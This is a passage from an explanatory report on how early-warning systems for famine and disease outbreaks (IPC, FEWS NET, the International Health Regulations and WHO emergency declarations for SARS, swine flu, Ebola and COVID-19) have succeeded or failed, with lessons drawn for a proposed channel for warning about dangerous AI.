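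The charge about Hamas applies mainly to the death figures. The estimates of hunger came largely from two separate surveys by outside data providers, one of which reached 1,004 households by telephone. The committee also consulted Israel's figures on food entering the Strip. There is little sign that the committee rushed to find famine. It had reviewed Gaza four times since December 2023 without classifying a famine. It also declined to classify North Gaza, where it thought conditions were similar or worse, because it had too little evidence. In December 2025, two months after a new ceasefire, the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

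### Dependence on one funder

FEWS NET's contract cost USAID about $64 million in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025), under half a percent of the roughly $15 billion a year the United States was spending on humanitarian aid. When the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, the network stopped work and its website and data became unavailable. Aid agencies lost its forecasts, which looked six to nine months ahead. In 2024 USAID had used them to choose which towns in Sudan's Nuba Mountains should receive food by air.

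Nothing equivalent replaced FEWS NET while it was offline. The IPC and WFP's HungerMap continued, but aid workers and experts told NPR that FEWS NET's data were the best available for their work. The IPC also depends on host governments in a way that FEWS NET does not. FEWS NET came back online in mid-2025 under the State Department.

NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its August 2026 outlook after the United States had cut aid to all three. Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International, believes officials did not want the damage from the cuts documented. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. After protests from former officials and the Rockefeller Foundation, the department promised to resume reporting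 on the three countries in September. FEWS NET had published nothing on Gaza's hunger crisis since autumn 2025.

Konyndyk's explanation is unproven, but FEWS NET came under pressure during both a Democratic and a Republican administration, so a change of government is unlikely to end it. The IPC is less dependent on any one government because several Western countries fund it and 19 organisations oversee it, but its small budget leaves it reliant on surveys done by others.

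### What protected the findings

Published thresholds helped because they turned accusations of bias into questions that outsiders could check, such as which malnutrition threshold applied. Using several sources also helped. At Zamzam, for example, the committee could use satellite images of graves alongside a survey that officials had dismissed.

Outside review can also catch exaggeration. In Yemen in 2023, Houthi rebels chose the people who collected the data and pressed for emergency ratings in towns where people had access to food, according to sources who spoke to Reuters. The Houthis deny this. A global IPC team found that the data overstated hunger, and the IPC did not publish the Houthi-led analysis. For security reasons, it did not publish its own evaluation either.

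None of these safeguards made governments act quickly. To limit delays, the IPC adopted a rule in November 2024 that its experts must take over the analysis within two weeks when evidence points to famine and a government is interfering or stalling. An AI warning channel would need a similar rule for cases where a developer, or the government that protects it, controls the evidence.

The rule cannot ensure that roads open or donors pay. Germany's ambassador to the UN agencies in Rome told Reuters that the German government would pay attention to a Phase 4 or 5 finding but could not guarantee a response. In 2023 donors supplied only 39% of the money agencies requested for food and nutrition worldwide.

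## SARS 2003 and the duty to report outbreaks

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials held nearly all the evidence of the outbreak and did not report it to the WHO for almost three months. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* gives a final count of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. Governments responded by rewriting the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states report outbreaks to the WHO.

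### From Foshan to a global alert

The dates below come mainly from WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), written while the epidemic was still going on.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2002 | 0 | The first known patient falls ill in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province |
| 27 November | 11 | A Canadian news-scanning system alerts the WHO to a possible flu outbreak in southern China |
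| 10 February 2003 | 86 | The WHO formally asks China for information for the second time |
| 11 February | 87 | China reports 305 cases and 5 deaths |
| 21 February | 97 | An infected doctor from Guangdong checks into a Hong Kong hotel |
| 28 February | 104 | Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, reports an unexplained severe pneumonia |
| 12 March | 116 | The WHO issues a global alert |
| 15 March | 119 | The WHO issues a rare emergency travel advisory |
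| 2 April | 137 | China lets a WHO team travel to Guangdong |

The doctor in the hotel infected at least 12 guests and visitors. They carried the virus into hospitals in Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto, where nobody had told staff that a new disease existed, so staff treated them without protection.

China continued to conceal cases after its report of 11 February. In late March the authorities raised the Guangdong figures from 305 cases and 5 deaths to 792 cases and 31 deaths, for a period that had ended on 28 February. In mid-April a WHO team in Beijing estimated that the city might have 200 cases, while the official count was 37. Four days later the government announced 339 previously undisclosed cases.

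The global alert seems to have worked. According to the WHO, every country outside China that imported cases after mid-March either prevented further transmission or kept it very low, and many hospital staff said the alert helped them recognise the disease quickly. The WHO was assessing its own alert, and some of these countries had other advantages, such as US emergency planning after the 2001 anthrax letters. Even so, the cities that received their first cases before the alert fared much worse. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* puts the cost of SARS to the world economy at between $30 billion and $100 billion.

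### Rumours ahead of the official report

The Canadian system was the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which the WHO had used since 1997. In 2003 it searched more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for key words and collected over 18,000 items a day. Software and human reviewers reduced these to about 200 that deserved the WHO's attention. GPHIN gave the first hint of about 40% of the 200 to 250 outbreaks that the WHO verified each year.

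ProMED, a non-governmental service that posts outbreak news without waiting for official clearance, reported SARS on 10 February, nearly three months after the first case. Its post came one day before the official report, according to *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* (Tsai, Tseng and colleagues, 2013). GPHIN's alert came 76 days before the official report but helped the WHO little. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes how the WHO formally asked China for more information and the government dismissed the request.

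According to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007), Guangdong's health authorities reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases to the ministry in Beijing in November 2002, so the delay was not simply a failure to notice the disease. In terms of the six steps of a warning, someone had detected the danger, but the warning stopped at the reporting step.

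The WHO can't fairly be blamed for not raising the alarm in November. The alert concerned possible influenza, in winter, and was one of roughly 200 items that day. Most such signals come to little. In more recent work, the WHO has averaged about 1,000 relevant signals, 35 new events and five rapid risk assessments a month, according to PAHO (2023), its regional office for the Americas. In November 2002, the WHO had no way to make a government answer a question about a rumour.

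Scanning also works better in some countries than in others. Tsai's team matched 322 reports of avian flu and H1N1 swine flu from 2003 to 2009 and found that ProMED published about four days before the WHO on average. The lead was longest in countries with the most civil liberties, presumably because newspapers there print outbreak news before the health ministry reports it. In a closed country, ProMED and the WHO may publish on the same day because both learned late. So scanning is probably least useful where concealment is most likely. It would also miss most of what an AI developer learns from private tests.

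### Why the old rules failed

According to *Lessons learnt from implementation of the International Health Regulations*, the original IHR of 1969 were designed for cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus. By 2003 the duty to notify covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. A list of named diseases cannot include one that is still unknown, so China broke no international reporting rule by staying silent about SARS.

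Even when the WHO knew of an outbreak, it could not alert its members unless the affected country consented. Governments sometimes failed to report even the listed diseases they were required to report, because they feared losing trade and tourism.

Member states had already voted to revise the rules in 1995, after cholera in Latin America, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire, but the work moved slowly until SARS made it urgent. They adopted the new rules in May 2005, and these took effect on 15 June 2007. According to Ge, the WHO first published outbreak information over a state's objections during SARS, so the revision partly gave a legal basis to something the WHO had already done.

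### The 2005 rules, step by step

The current text appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Clinics and local offices pass reports of unusual illness up to the national level, where officials must assess urgent ones within 48 hours. For this they use a flowchart, Annex 2, which sorts events into three groups:

- A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or human flu of a new subtype always requires notification.
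- Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and some similar diseases always require officials to work through four questions.
- Any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause, goes through the same four questions.

The last group closes the gap that SARS exposed. The 2024 amendments added a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause.

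The four questions are whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment, through its National Focal Point, an office that must be reachable at all times. The fourth question is odd because the risk of foreign restrictions counts towards the duty to report but is also a government's main reason for not reporting.

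Notifications are confidential at first. The WHO generally may not share the information with other states until, for example, it confirms that the disease has spread across borders or its Director-General declares a public health emergency of international concern, the formal global alarm.

The WHO may also act on unofficial sources such as ProMED and GPHIN, but it must first put the report to the government concerned and try to verify it. The government then has 24 hours to give an initial reply and whatever information it has. If it refuses the WHO's offer to assess the event together, the WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough. The 2024 amendments changed this "may" to "should". States must also tell the WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, when they find imported cases that point to a danger abroad. Cases detected at neighbours' airports and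 hospitals could therefore expose an outbreak that a government is trying to hide, as could its own press.

The rules still leave a reluctant government considerable room to delay or avoid reporting. The 24-hour deadline runs from the end of the assessment, not from the first case, so a slow assessment postpones it. The government also answers the four questions itself. Politics can influence reporting even in countries with open procedures. For example, *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the British office to get sign-off from the health ministry before it reports a case of a disease that states must always report. The rules impose no penalty on a state that breaks them. The WHO cannot fine anyone and needs permission to send in inspectors, so the most it can do is publish what it knows.

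### SARS run through Annex 2

SARS is now on the always-notified list, so this exercise treats it as the unknown disease it was on 11 February 2003.

| Question | What officials knew | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | 305 cases and 5 deaths, with about 30% of cases among health workers | Yes |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Nobody had identified the cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | No known cases abroad, but heavy traffic between Guangdong and Hong Kong | Arguably yes |
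| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Hong Kong media were covering the outbreak and the WHO had asked about it twice | Probably yes |

The first two answers are enough to require notification, and neither depends on hundreds of cases. Annex 2 lists infections among health staff as a sign of serious impact and an unknown agent as a sign of an unusual event. A few nurses with pneumonia that the laboratory could not explain would therefore have been enough to require notification weeks earlier.

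An official who preferred not to report the outbreak could still have argued that the rules did not require it. Pneumonia is common in winter, five deaths among 305 patients is under 2%, and China told the WHO in February that the outbreak was under control. If the new rules had applied on 27 November, when GPHIN raised its alert, China would have had to reply within a day, but it could have said it was dealing with seasonal flu. The WHO would then have needed evidence from another source to contradict it.

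### Why a state might hide an outbreak

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) treat reporting as a signalling game in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, the published version of their 2007 draft. A government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak, and its trading partners must decide how to react to its report or its silence. A report may bring medical help but is also likely to bring trade sanctions.

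An invented example shows how the choice works. Suppose that reporting costs a country 10 in lost trade and tourism and brings help worth 3, for a net loss of 7. Hiding costs nothing if it succeeds and 12 if others find out. If the chance of being found out is *p*, hiding costs 12*p* on average. The country does better by reporting only if 12*p* is more than 7, which means that *p* must exceed 7/12, or about 58%. Changing one number at a time moves this threshold:

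| Change to the example | Report only if the chance of exposure exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Help for those who report rises from 3 to 6 | 33% |
| Losses from reporting fall from 10 to 6 | 25% |
| The cost of exposure rises from 12 to 20 | 35% |
| Partners also shun silent countries that they merely suspect, at a cost of 2 | 50% |
| Losses from reporting rise from 10 to 13 | 83% |

The last two rows illustrate results from Malani and Laxminarayan's model. Sanctions based on suspicion of an undetected outbreak can encourage reporting, contrary to the usual view of sanctions, because a country can no longer protect its trade by staying silent. Better detection technology may not bring more reports, because when a country's tests are good, its partners take a positive result more seriously and cut off more trade. Malani and Laxminarayan see more promise in informal surveillance. News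 reports and rumours can reveal an outbreak whatever the government decides, and are less likely to discourage it from reporting.

The arithmetic leaves out the harm a hidden outbreak does at home, which should push governments towards reporting. In early 2003 that harm was considerable, and some Chinese officials lost their jobs. But the losses from a report are immediate and fairly certain, while an official can hope that a small outbreak will die out before anyone notices.

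There is evidence that the expected consequences of reporting an outbreak affect whether governments report it. *Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) analysed how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that delays came from unwillingness as well as inability, so better laboratories alone would not eliminate them. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied reports of meningitis from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Reporting fell after vaccination rules for pilgrims to Mecca became stricter, and it rose once a report brought a country vaccines. This is the most useful of these findings for designing a warning channel, because it shows that countries made the same kind of report less often when it brought disadvantages and more often when it brought benefits.

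### Peru, Surat and Omicron

Reporting an outbreak can lead to large economic losses. Peru reported cholera in 1991, as the international rules then required. Neighbouring countries banned its food, and Malani and Laxminarayan's 2007 draft puts the loss at $790 million. In 1994 pneumonic plague broke out in the Indian city of Surat. It killed only about 50 people, but several countries stopped flights from India or refused Indian goods, and the episode cost the country well over a billion dollars.

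South Africa had a similar experience in 2021. On 24 November its scientists reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron. Within days Britain, the European Union, the United States and many others barred or restricted travellers from southern Africa, although the WHO advised against it. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the variant had already reached Europe. South African officials complained that the bans punished the country for being good at sequencing viruses.

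None of the three governments had much chance of hiding its outbreak, so their reports are only weak evidence against the idea that heavy losses lead to concealment. Cholera spread through Peru on a huge scale, hundreds of thousands of people fled Surat, and laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong found Omicron at about the same time as South Africa did. When exposure is almost certain, the example predicts that a government will report even if its losses are larger than 10. The cases are better evidence of the penalty's size than of its effect on behaviour, because successful concealment is rarely recorded.

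The WHO has little power to reduce the penalty countries face for reporting an outbreak. During the 2009 flu pandemic it advised four times against closing borders or limiting travel. *Outbreak Related Travel Restrictions* reports that half of the 56 countries that answered a WHO survey nevertheless advised their citizens against travelling to affected states. Nearly a million people cancelled trips to Mexico, at an estimated cost of $2.8 billion to its tourism industry.

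Omicron is probably the closest of these cases to AI. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more dangers than one that hardly tests, just as South Africa found a variant that was already circulating elsewhere. If regulators and customers punish developers for the dangers they report, they give careful companies a reason to test less.

### Whether reporting became faster after 2005

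*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) examined 347 outbreaks reported in the WHO's public bulletin, Disease Outbreak News. The median outbreak took 20 days to discover, 32 days to become public and 49 days to appear in the bulletin. Discovery sped up by about 5.5% a year and public communication by about 2.5%.

The evidence that the new rules caused this is weak. After they took effect in June 2007, the chance of discovering an outbreak on any given day was 84% higher, but the speed of public communication did not change significantly. Concealment would mainly slow communication, because a government cannot hide an outbreak it has not found. When Kluberg's team repeated the comparison with other dates, the improvement in discovery was largest around June 2005, two years before the rules applied. States may have started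 to comply as soon as they agreed on the text, but the shock of SARS and the spread of the internet would fit the timing equally well.

Very long delays did become rarer. Before the rules took effect, an average of 2.4 outbreaks a year took more than 117 days to become public, compared with 0.75 a year afterwards. The data cover only outbreaks that the WHO eventually published. If the rules exposed some outbreaks that governments would once have hidden for good, and these came out late, the average delay could look worse even though reporting had improved.

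Ge avoids part of this problem by counting reports instead of days. The data cover 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, and Ge measures each country's political distance from the United States by how differently it votes at the United Nations. After 2005, outbreak reports rose more among countries far from the United States than among those close to it. Ge argues that the distant countries expect harsher travel bans and less help, so they had the most reason to hide outbreaks while the WHO needed their consent to publish. Once the WHO could publish without it, hiding outbreaks protected them less. Political distance from China or Russia made no such difference.

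The pattern held when Ge removed every report that showed no sign of government cooperation, which suggests the extra reports were not just ones the WHO published on its own. It also held after controlling for the number of outbreaks in a separate medical database. Ge's results don't measure reporting speed, but they are the best evidence that the WHO's power to publish changed what governments did, even without penalties.

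Many delays also arise before a national government has anything to report, and the 24-hour deadline does not address them. In January 2026, *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* reported that, at the local level, field epidemiologists see too few staff, poor access to laboratory tests, and political, economic and bureaucratic obstacles to passing bad news upwards.

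## Swine flu, Ebola and COVID-19, three uses of the global health alarm

The rules that states adopted after SARS also let the WHO's Director-General warn every government at once by declaring a public health emergency of international concern, the formal global alarm. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger of swine flu in 2009, of waiting far too long over Ebola in 2014 and of losing a crucial week over COVID-19 in 2020.

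### How the alarm works

An event justifies the alarm if it is extraordinary, threatens other countries through the spread of disease, and may need a coordinated international response. The rules set no minimum number of cases or deaths.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the rules for declaring an emergency, as amended that year. A Director-General who thinks an emergency is under way must consult the government of the affected country. If the two agree, an emergency committee of outside experts advises on what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. According to WHO (2023), the Director-General picks the members to suit the event and gives them the agenda and the evidence, and they elect their own chair. The Director-General makes the final decision and can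 overrule both the committee and the affected government.

The alarm comes with "temporary recommendations" on matters such as testing, isolation and travel, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The American Society of International Law's note *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains that such recommendations are technical advice and do not legally bind states, though they serve as a benchmark for national measures. A government that goes further than the WHO advises, by turning away travellers or goods or holding them for more than 24 hours, must give its reasons, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the first review of the rules, called the lack of enforceable sanctions the rules' most important structural shortcoming.

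The alarm has few automatic effects. It lets the WHO share what the affected government told it in confidence and offer more help. It does not oblige any government to pay for a response, and the Director-General can draw on the WHO's small emergency fund without an alarm. The alarm therefore works mainly by getting the attention of ministers, journalists and donors.

### Swine flu, April 2009 to August 2010

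In April 2009 laboratories in North America identified a new H1N1 flu virus in patients from Mexico and the United States. Margaret Chan, then Director-General of the WHO, declared an emergency on 25 April, the first under the new rules. The virus carried genes from pig flu, so journalists called it swine flu. Several countries banned pork from North America, although the WHO said the meat was safe, and one ordered a cull of all its pigs.

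Besides the alarm, the WHO had a six-phase scale for flu, which measured how widely a new virus was spreading among people. Chan raised it to Phase 4 on 27 April and Phase 5 on 29 April, when laboratories had confirmed 148 cases in nine countries. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 cases. On 11 June, Chan followed the committee's unanimous advice and moved to Phase 6, which meant a pandemic.

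The scale did not measure how ill people became. Chan said on 11 June that the pandemic would probably be moderate in severity and that most patients recovered without treatment. Two days earlier, Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official responsible for health security, had told reporters that Phase 6 would mean wider spread, not that more people were falling seriously ill. But many governments had written their plans for the far deadlier H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections.

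Some governments also had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when the WHO declared Phase 6. The first vaccine arrived about five months after they placed their orders, when public concern was already fading in some countries. Most people turned out to need one dose instead of the expected two. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million and vaccinated about 6 million people.

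Critics accused the WHO of overstating the threat, among them the British politician Paul Flynn, who investigated for the Council of Europe. Some suggested that it had done so to enrich drug companies. Two of the WHO's own actions made these accusations easier to believe. In 2009, without notice or explanation, its staff reworded a web page that had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO also kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret until the pandemic was over. When it published them in August 2010, the public learned that five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest.

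### What the Fineberg review found

Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the 2011 review. The committee had full access to WHO documents, interviewed staff and company representatives, and heard from critics, including Flynn and the editor of the *British Medical Journal*. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, the WHO's decisions. It also found that the WHO had delayed Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to trigger contracts.

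The WHO had proposed the review and supplied its support staff, so it was not fully independent, and a search of documents can miss influence that nobody wrote down. The review's members still criticised the WHO for failing to give a consistent measure of severity, handling conflicts of interest slowly, cutting back press conferences after June and refusing to admit that some criticism was fair. The WHO had kept the committee's names secret to shield members from outside pressure, which made people suspect it had something to hide.

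An expert body that judges AI alerts would probably have a worse version of this problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models work or have worked for the companies that build them.

### Whether it was a false alarm

Laboratories confirmed 18,449 deaths from the 2009 swine flu virus, but most people who die of flu are never tested. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and elsewhere made the first global estimate, which was 151,700 to 575,400 deaths in the first year (CDC, 2012). Their central figure was about 284,000, according to *CDC estimate of global H1N1 pandemic deaths* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The researchers took illness rates from countries that had measured them, applied the death rates among patients in rich countries, and adjusted for how often people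 in poorer countries die of lung infections. The range is wide because they had case data from only 12 countries and death rates from five.

The other main estimate is lower, at up to 203,000 deaths. It comes from Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013), *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, who used death registers that Dawood's team did not have. Most of the gap arises because Simonsen's team counted only respiratory deaths, while Dawood's total included about 83,000 deaths from heart disease and strokes that flu brought on. Without them, Dawood's figure is about 201,000.

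These totals resemble those of a relatively mild ordinary flu season, as Fineberg observed in CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, but the victims were much younger. Dawood's team estimated that 80% were under 65, whereas in an ordinary season 80–90% are 65 or older. The pandemic therefore caused the loss of about three times as many years of life as the same number of deaths would in an ordinary season. It still killed a smaller share of humanity than earlier pandemics, at most about 0.01%, compared with 0.03% in 1968 and 1–3% in 1918.

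Whether the swine flu alarm was false depends on which danger people thought the WHO was warning them about. The alarm and the pandemic phases concerned the worldwide spread of a new virus, which reached more than 214 countries and territories. Many people understood "pandemic" to mean mass death, which did not come. The WHO is partly to blame for that misunderstanding, since its own web page had used the word in that sense.

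Governments also had to order vaccine before anyone knew how severe the virus would be. The early evidence was frightening. Of 899 hospital patients in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August, President Obama's science advisers published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, the midpoint of which was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths. If governments had waited for better data, the vaccine would have arrived after the main waves of infection. Ordering early was reasonable, though governments might have saved money with contracts that let them cut their orders as the evidence improved.

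### Ebola, from 49 cases to 1,711

The first known victim of the West African Ebola epidemic was a small boy who died in a forest village in south-eastern Guinea in December 2013. Health workers did not recognise the disease until March 2014. On 23 March the WHO announced that Guinea had reported 49 cases and 29 deaths.

On 31 March MSF, whose teams were treating patients in Guinea, called the epidemic's spread unprecedented. A WHO spokesman replied the next day that the outbreak was still relatively small. The virus had already crossed into Liberia, and in May Sierra Leone confirmed its first case. In June MSF said the epidemic was out of control. Chan convened an emergency committee in August and declared an emergency on the 8th, when countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths.

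The WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an international emergency on 8 August 2014, 138 days after it announced the outbreak in March. Reported cases had multiplied by 35 in that time. By the end of the epidemic, the three worst-hit countries had recorded more than 28,600 cases, about 94% of them after the declaration, and more than 11,300 deaths. Large-scale help took even longer. The United States did not announce that it would send troops to build treatment centres until mid-September, five weeks after the declaration.

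The WHO appointed a panel of outside experts, led by former Oxfam chief Barbara Stocking, to find out what had gone wrong. In July 2015 the panel reported "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. Warnings from experienced field staff had either failed to reach senior leaders or failed to persuade them. The panel said the WHO lacked a culture of quick decisions, and its leaders seem to have hoped that diplomacy would be enough. The panel also faulted member states. Nearly a quarter of them had imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not recommended, which gave affected governments a reason to resist an alarm.

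Reporters found more specific reasons. In March 2015 the Associated Press published internal emails showing that WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency in early June, two months before Chan did so. One senior official called a declaration a last resort. A 10 June memo warned Chan that the affected countries could see a declaration as a hostile act and might cooperate less. Staff also worried about the effect on mining companies and on the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. *The New York Times* had earlier reported that the WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises had fallen by about half, from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15.

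Bruce Aylward, who led the WHO's Ebola response later in 2014, told the Associated Press that the alarm had not been a magic bullet. Many governments responded first by trying to keep West Africans out instead of sending people and money. Aylward was defending his employer, but the travel bans and the five-week wait for American troops support his point.

### Whether the criticism of 2009 caused the delay

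Many commentators have suggested that the WHO hesitated over Ebola because critics had attacked it over swine flu. This is plausible, since Chan was Director-General both times and the Fineberg review had recorded how much the affair damaged trust in the WHO. An official who had spent two years answering charges of scaremongering could easily want more certainty the next time.

But the direct evidence is thin. The emails contain other reasons for waiting, namely the reaction of the affected governments and the economic harm. Officials also had good reason to underestimate the outbreak, because health workers had stopped every earlier Ebola outbreak, the largest of which had involved only about 425 people. Anyone relying on that record would have expected this one to end soon too, whatever had happened in 2009.

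The best evidence against the theory is that Chan declared an emergency over polio on 5 May 2014, between the first Ebola reports and the Ebola alarm, so the WHO had not become unwilling to raise alarms in general. Polio was an easier decision, though, because governments had already agreed to eradicate it and few people would call the alarm an overreaction. Criticism of the 2009 swine flu alarm may have made the WHO more cautious about doubtful cases, but the known reasons are enough to explain the Ebola delay.

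### COVID-19 and the week in January

On 31 December 2019 the WHO picked up a notice from Wuhan's health commission about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. ProMED, the outbreak news service, had posted the news the day before, as it had with SARS. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January, and China replied two days later. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, but Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

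The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said afterwards that the members had split about evenly on whether to declare an emergency. Opponents cited the small number of cases abroad and China's measures, which from 23 January included the lockdown of Wuhan. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, could have declared an emergency despite the split, but did not. When the committee met again on 30 January, almost all its members favoured declaring one, and Tedros did so.

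Confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818 in that week. The rise overstates how fast the virus was spreading, because laboratories in China were also working through a backlog of tests. Only 82 of the cases were outside China, in 18 countries. By 29 February about 6,000 were outside China. On 11 March, with 118,000 cases worldwide, Tedros began calling the outbreak a pandemic and complained of "alarming levels of inaction". The word had no legal force under the rules, yet many governments imposed their main restrictions only after he used it.

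The World Health Assembly, in which all the WHO's member states vote, asked for an independent inquiry, led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. Their Independent Panel reported in May 2021 that the committee should have backed an alarm at its first meeting. The panel called February 2020 a lost month, in which too many governments waited to see what would happen instead of finding cases, tracing contacts and buying protective equipment. It said the rules were more likely to constrain rapid action than to help it. It recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks immediately, without the consent of the country concerned, and send investigators at short notice.

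In an interim report that January, the panel had also found that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully at the start. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry replied that China had been the first to sound the alarm, and that its decisive action on incomplete information had given other countries time. Wuhan's lockdown did give them some time, and the notice of 31 December was public. But officials had known of the cluster for more than three weeks before the lockdown, and for most of that time they had said there was no clear evidence of spread between people.

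Tedros has defended the timing of the alarm by pointing out that on 30 January there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China. That is accurate, but the rules are concerned with the risk of international spread, and by 23 January laboratories had already confirmed cases in Thailand, Japan, South Korea and the United States. A better defence is that, even if the alarm was a week late, it gave governments six weeks before the pandemic announcement, and many did not use them. Had the alarm come on 23 January, those governments might not have used the extra week either. It would have helped countries that were ready to act, such as South Korea, more than those that were waiting.

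According to *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023), the WHO initially advised against any restriction on travel or trade during COVID-19, but virtually every country later restricted travel. *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* (2024) cites a WHO estimate that the pandemic cost almost 15 million lives.

### One level or several

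During all three outbreaks, the Director-General could either declare an emergency or not declare one, and had no official way to say that an outbreak was alarming but did not yet qualify. The committee that split in January 2020 complained of this and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level, which the Stocking panel had already recommended in 2015. With such a level, an official who feared that a full alarm would anger a government could issue a milder one sooner.

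The main argument against adding more alarm levels comes from the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The Fineberg review found the six flu phases needlessly complex because there were more phases than distinct responses. Famine warnings had a similar problem in 2011, when donors to Somalia waited for the top phase. A lower level of alarm is likely to help only if governments have agreed on a specific response to it, such as releasing a sum of money or sending a team. Without that agreement, the lower level gives governments another reason to wait.

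Governments can also respond to an outbreak without a global alarm. On 2 May 2026 Britain notified the WHO, through the channels set up under the rules, of an unknown respiratory disease aboard a cruise ship, the MV Hondius. The WHO told all its member states and worked with about 30 governments to get the passengers home and into quarantine (WHO, 2026). The cause was a hantavirus, and by 15 May there had been 10 cases and three deaths, with no deaths since the day of the notification. A ship makes such a response easier, because the operator has a list of everyone who was exposed.

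Clark now argues that the alarm comes too late to be the main defence. In October 2026 the Independent Panel published a report on mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, for which Tedros had declared emergencies in 2022 and 2024. In 2022 he overruled most of the committee to do so. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, reports that rich countries vaccinated people after the first alarm while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the centre of the epidemic, had no vaccine. By 2023 cases there were rising and a new variant was spreading, but the second alarm came only in August 2024. The panel wants governments to spend more on local clinics and on research into neglected diseases. Doing more before an alarm would help, but some outbreaks will still need one.

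### A fast alarm in 2026

In May 2026 Tedros acted much sooner than the WHO had in 2014 or 2020. Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus that had no approved vaccine or treatment, caused the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The table counts from the first report or signal that reached the WHO.

| Outbreak | First report to the WHO | Alarm | Days between | Cases reported by the alarm |
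|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1,711 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 7,818 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | 10 confirmed and 246 suspected |

Tedros consulted the health ministers of both countries and declared the emergency before convening a committee. According to WHO (2026), no Director-General had done that before. The committee met two days later and agreed. Tedros acted before there was a full count of cases, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, two infected travellers with no apparent link to each other had reached Uganda's capital, and at least four health workers had died. These findings suggested that the outbreak was much larger than anyone had yet found. In the statement, WHO also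 thanked both governments for their frankness and told other countries not to close their borders.

Even so, the epidemic grew very large. When the committee met again on 18 August, Congo had reported about 5,000 cases, and based on models, the true number might have been three or four times higher. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records the committee's view that basic measures, such as finding cases and tracing their contacts, had not reached enough people to stop transmission. War and displacement kept health workers out of some of the worst-hit areas, and many residents did not trust them. WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November.

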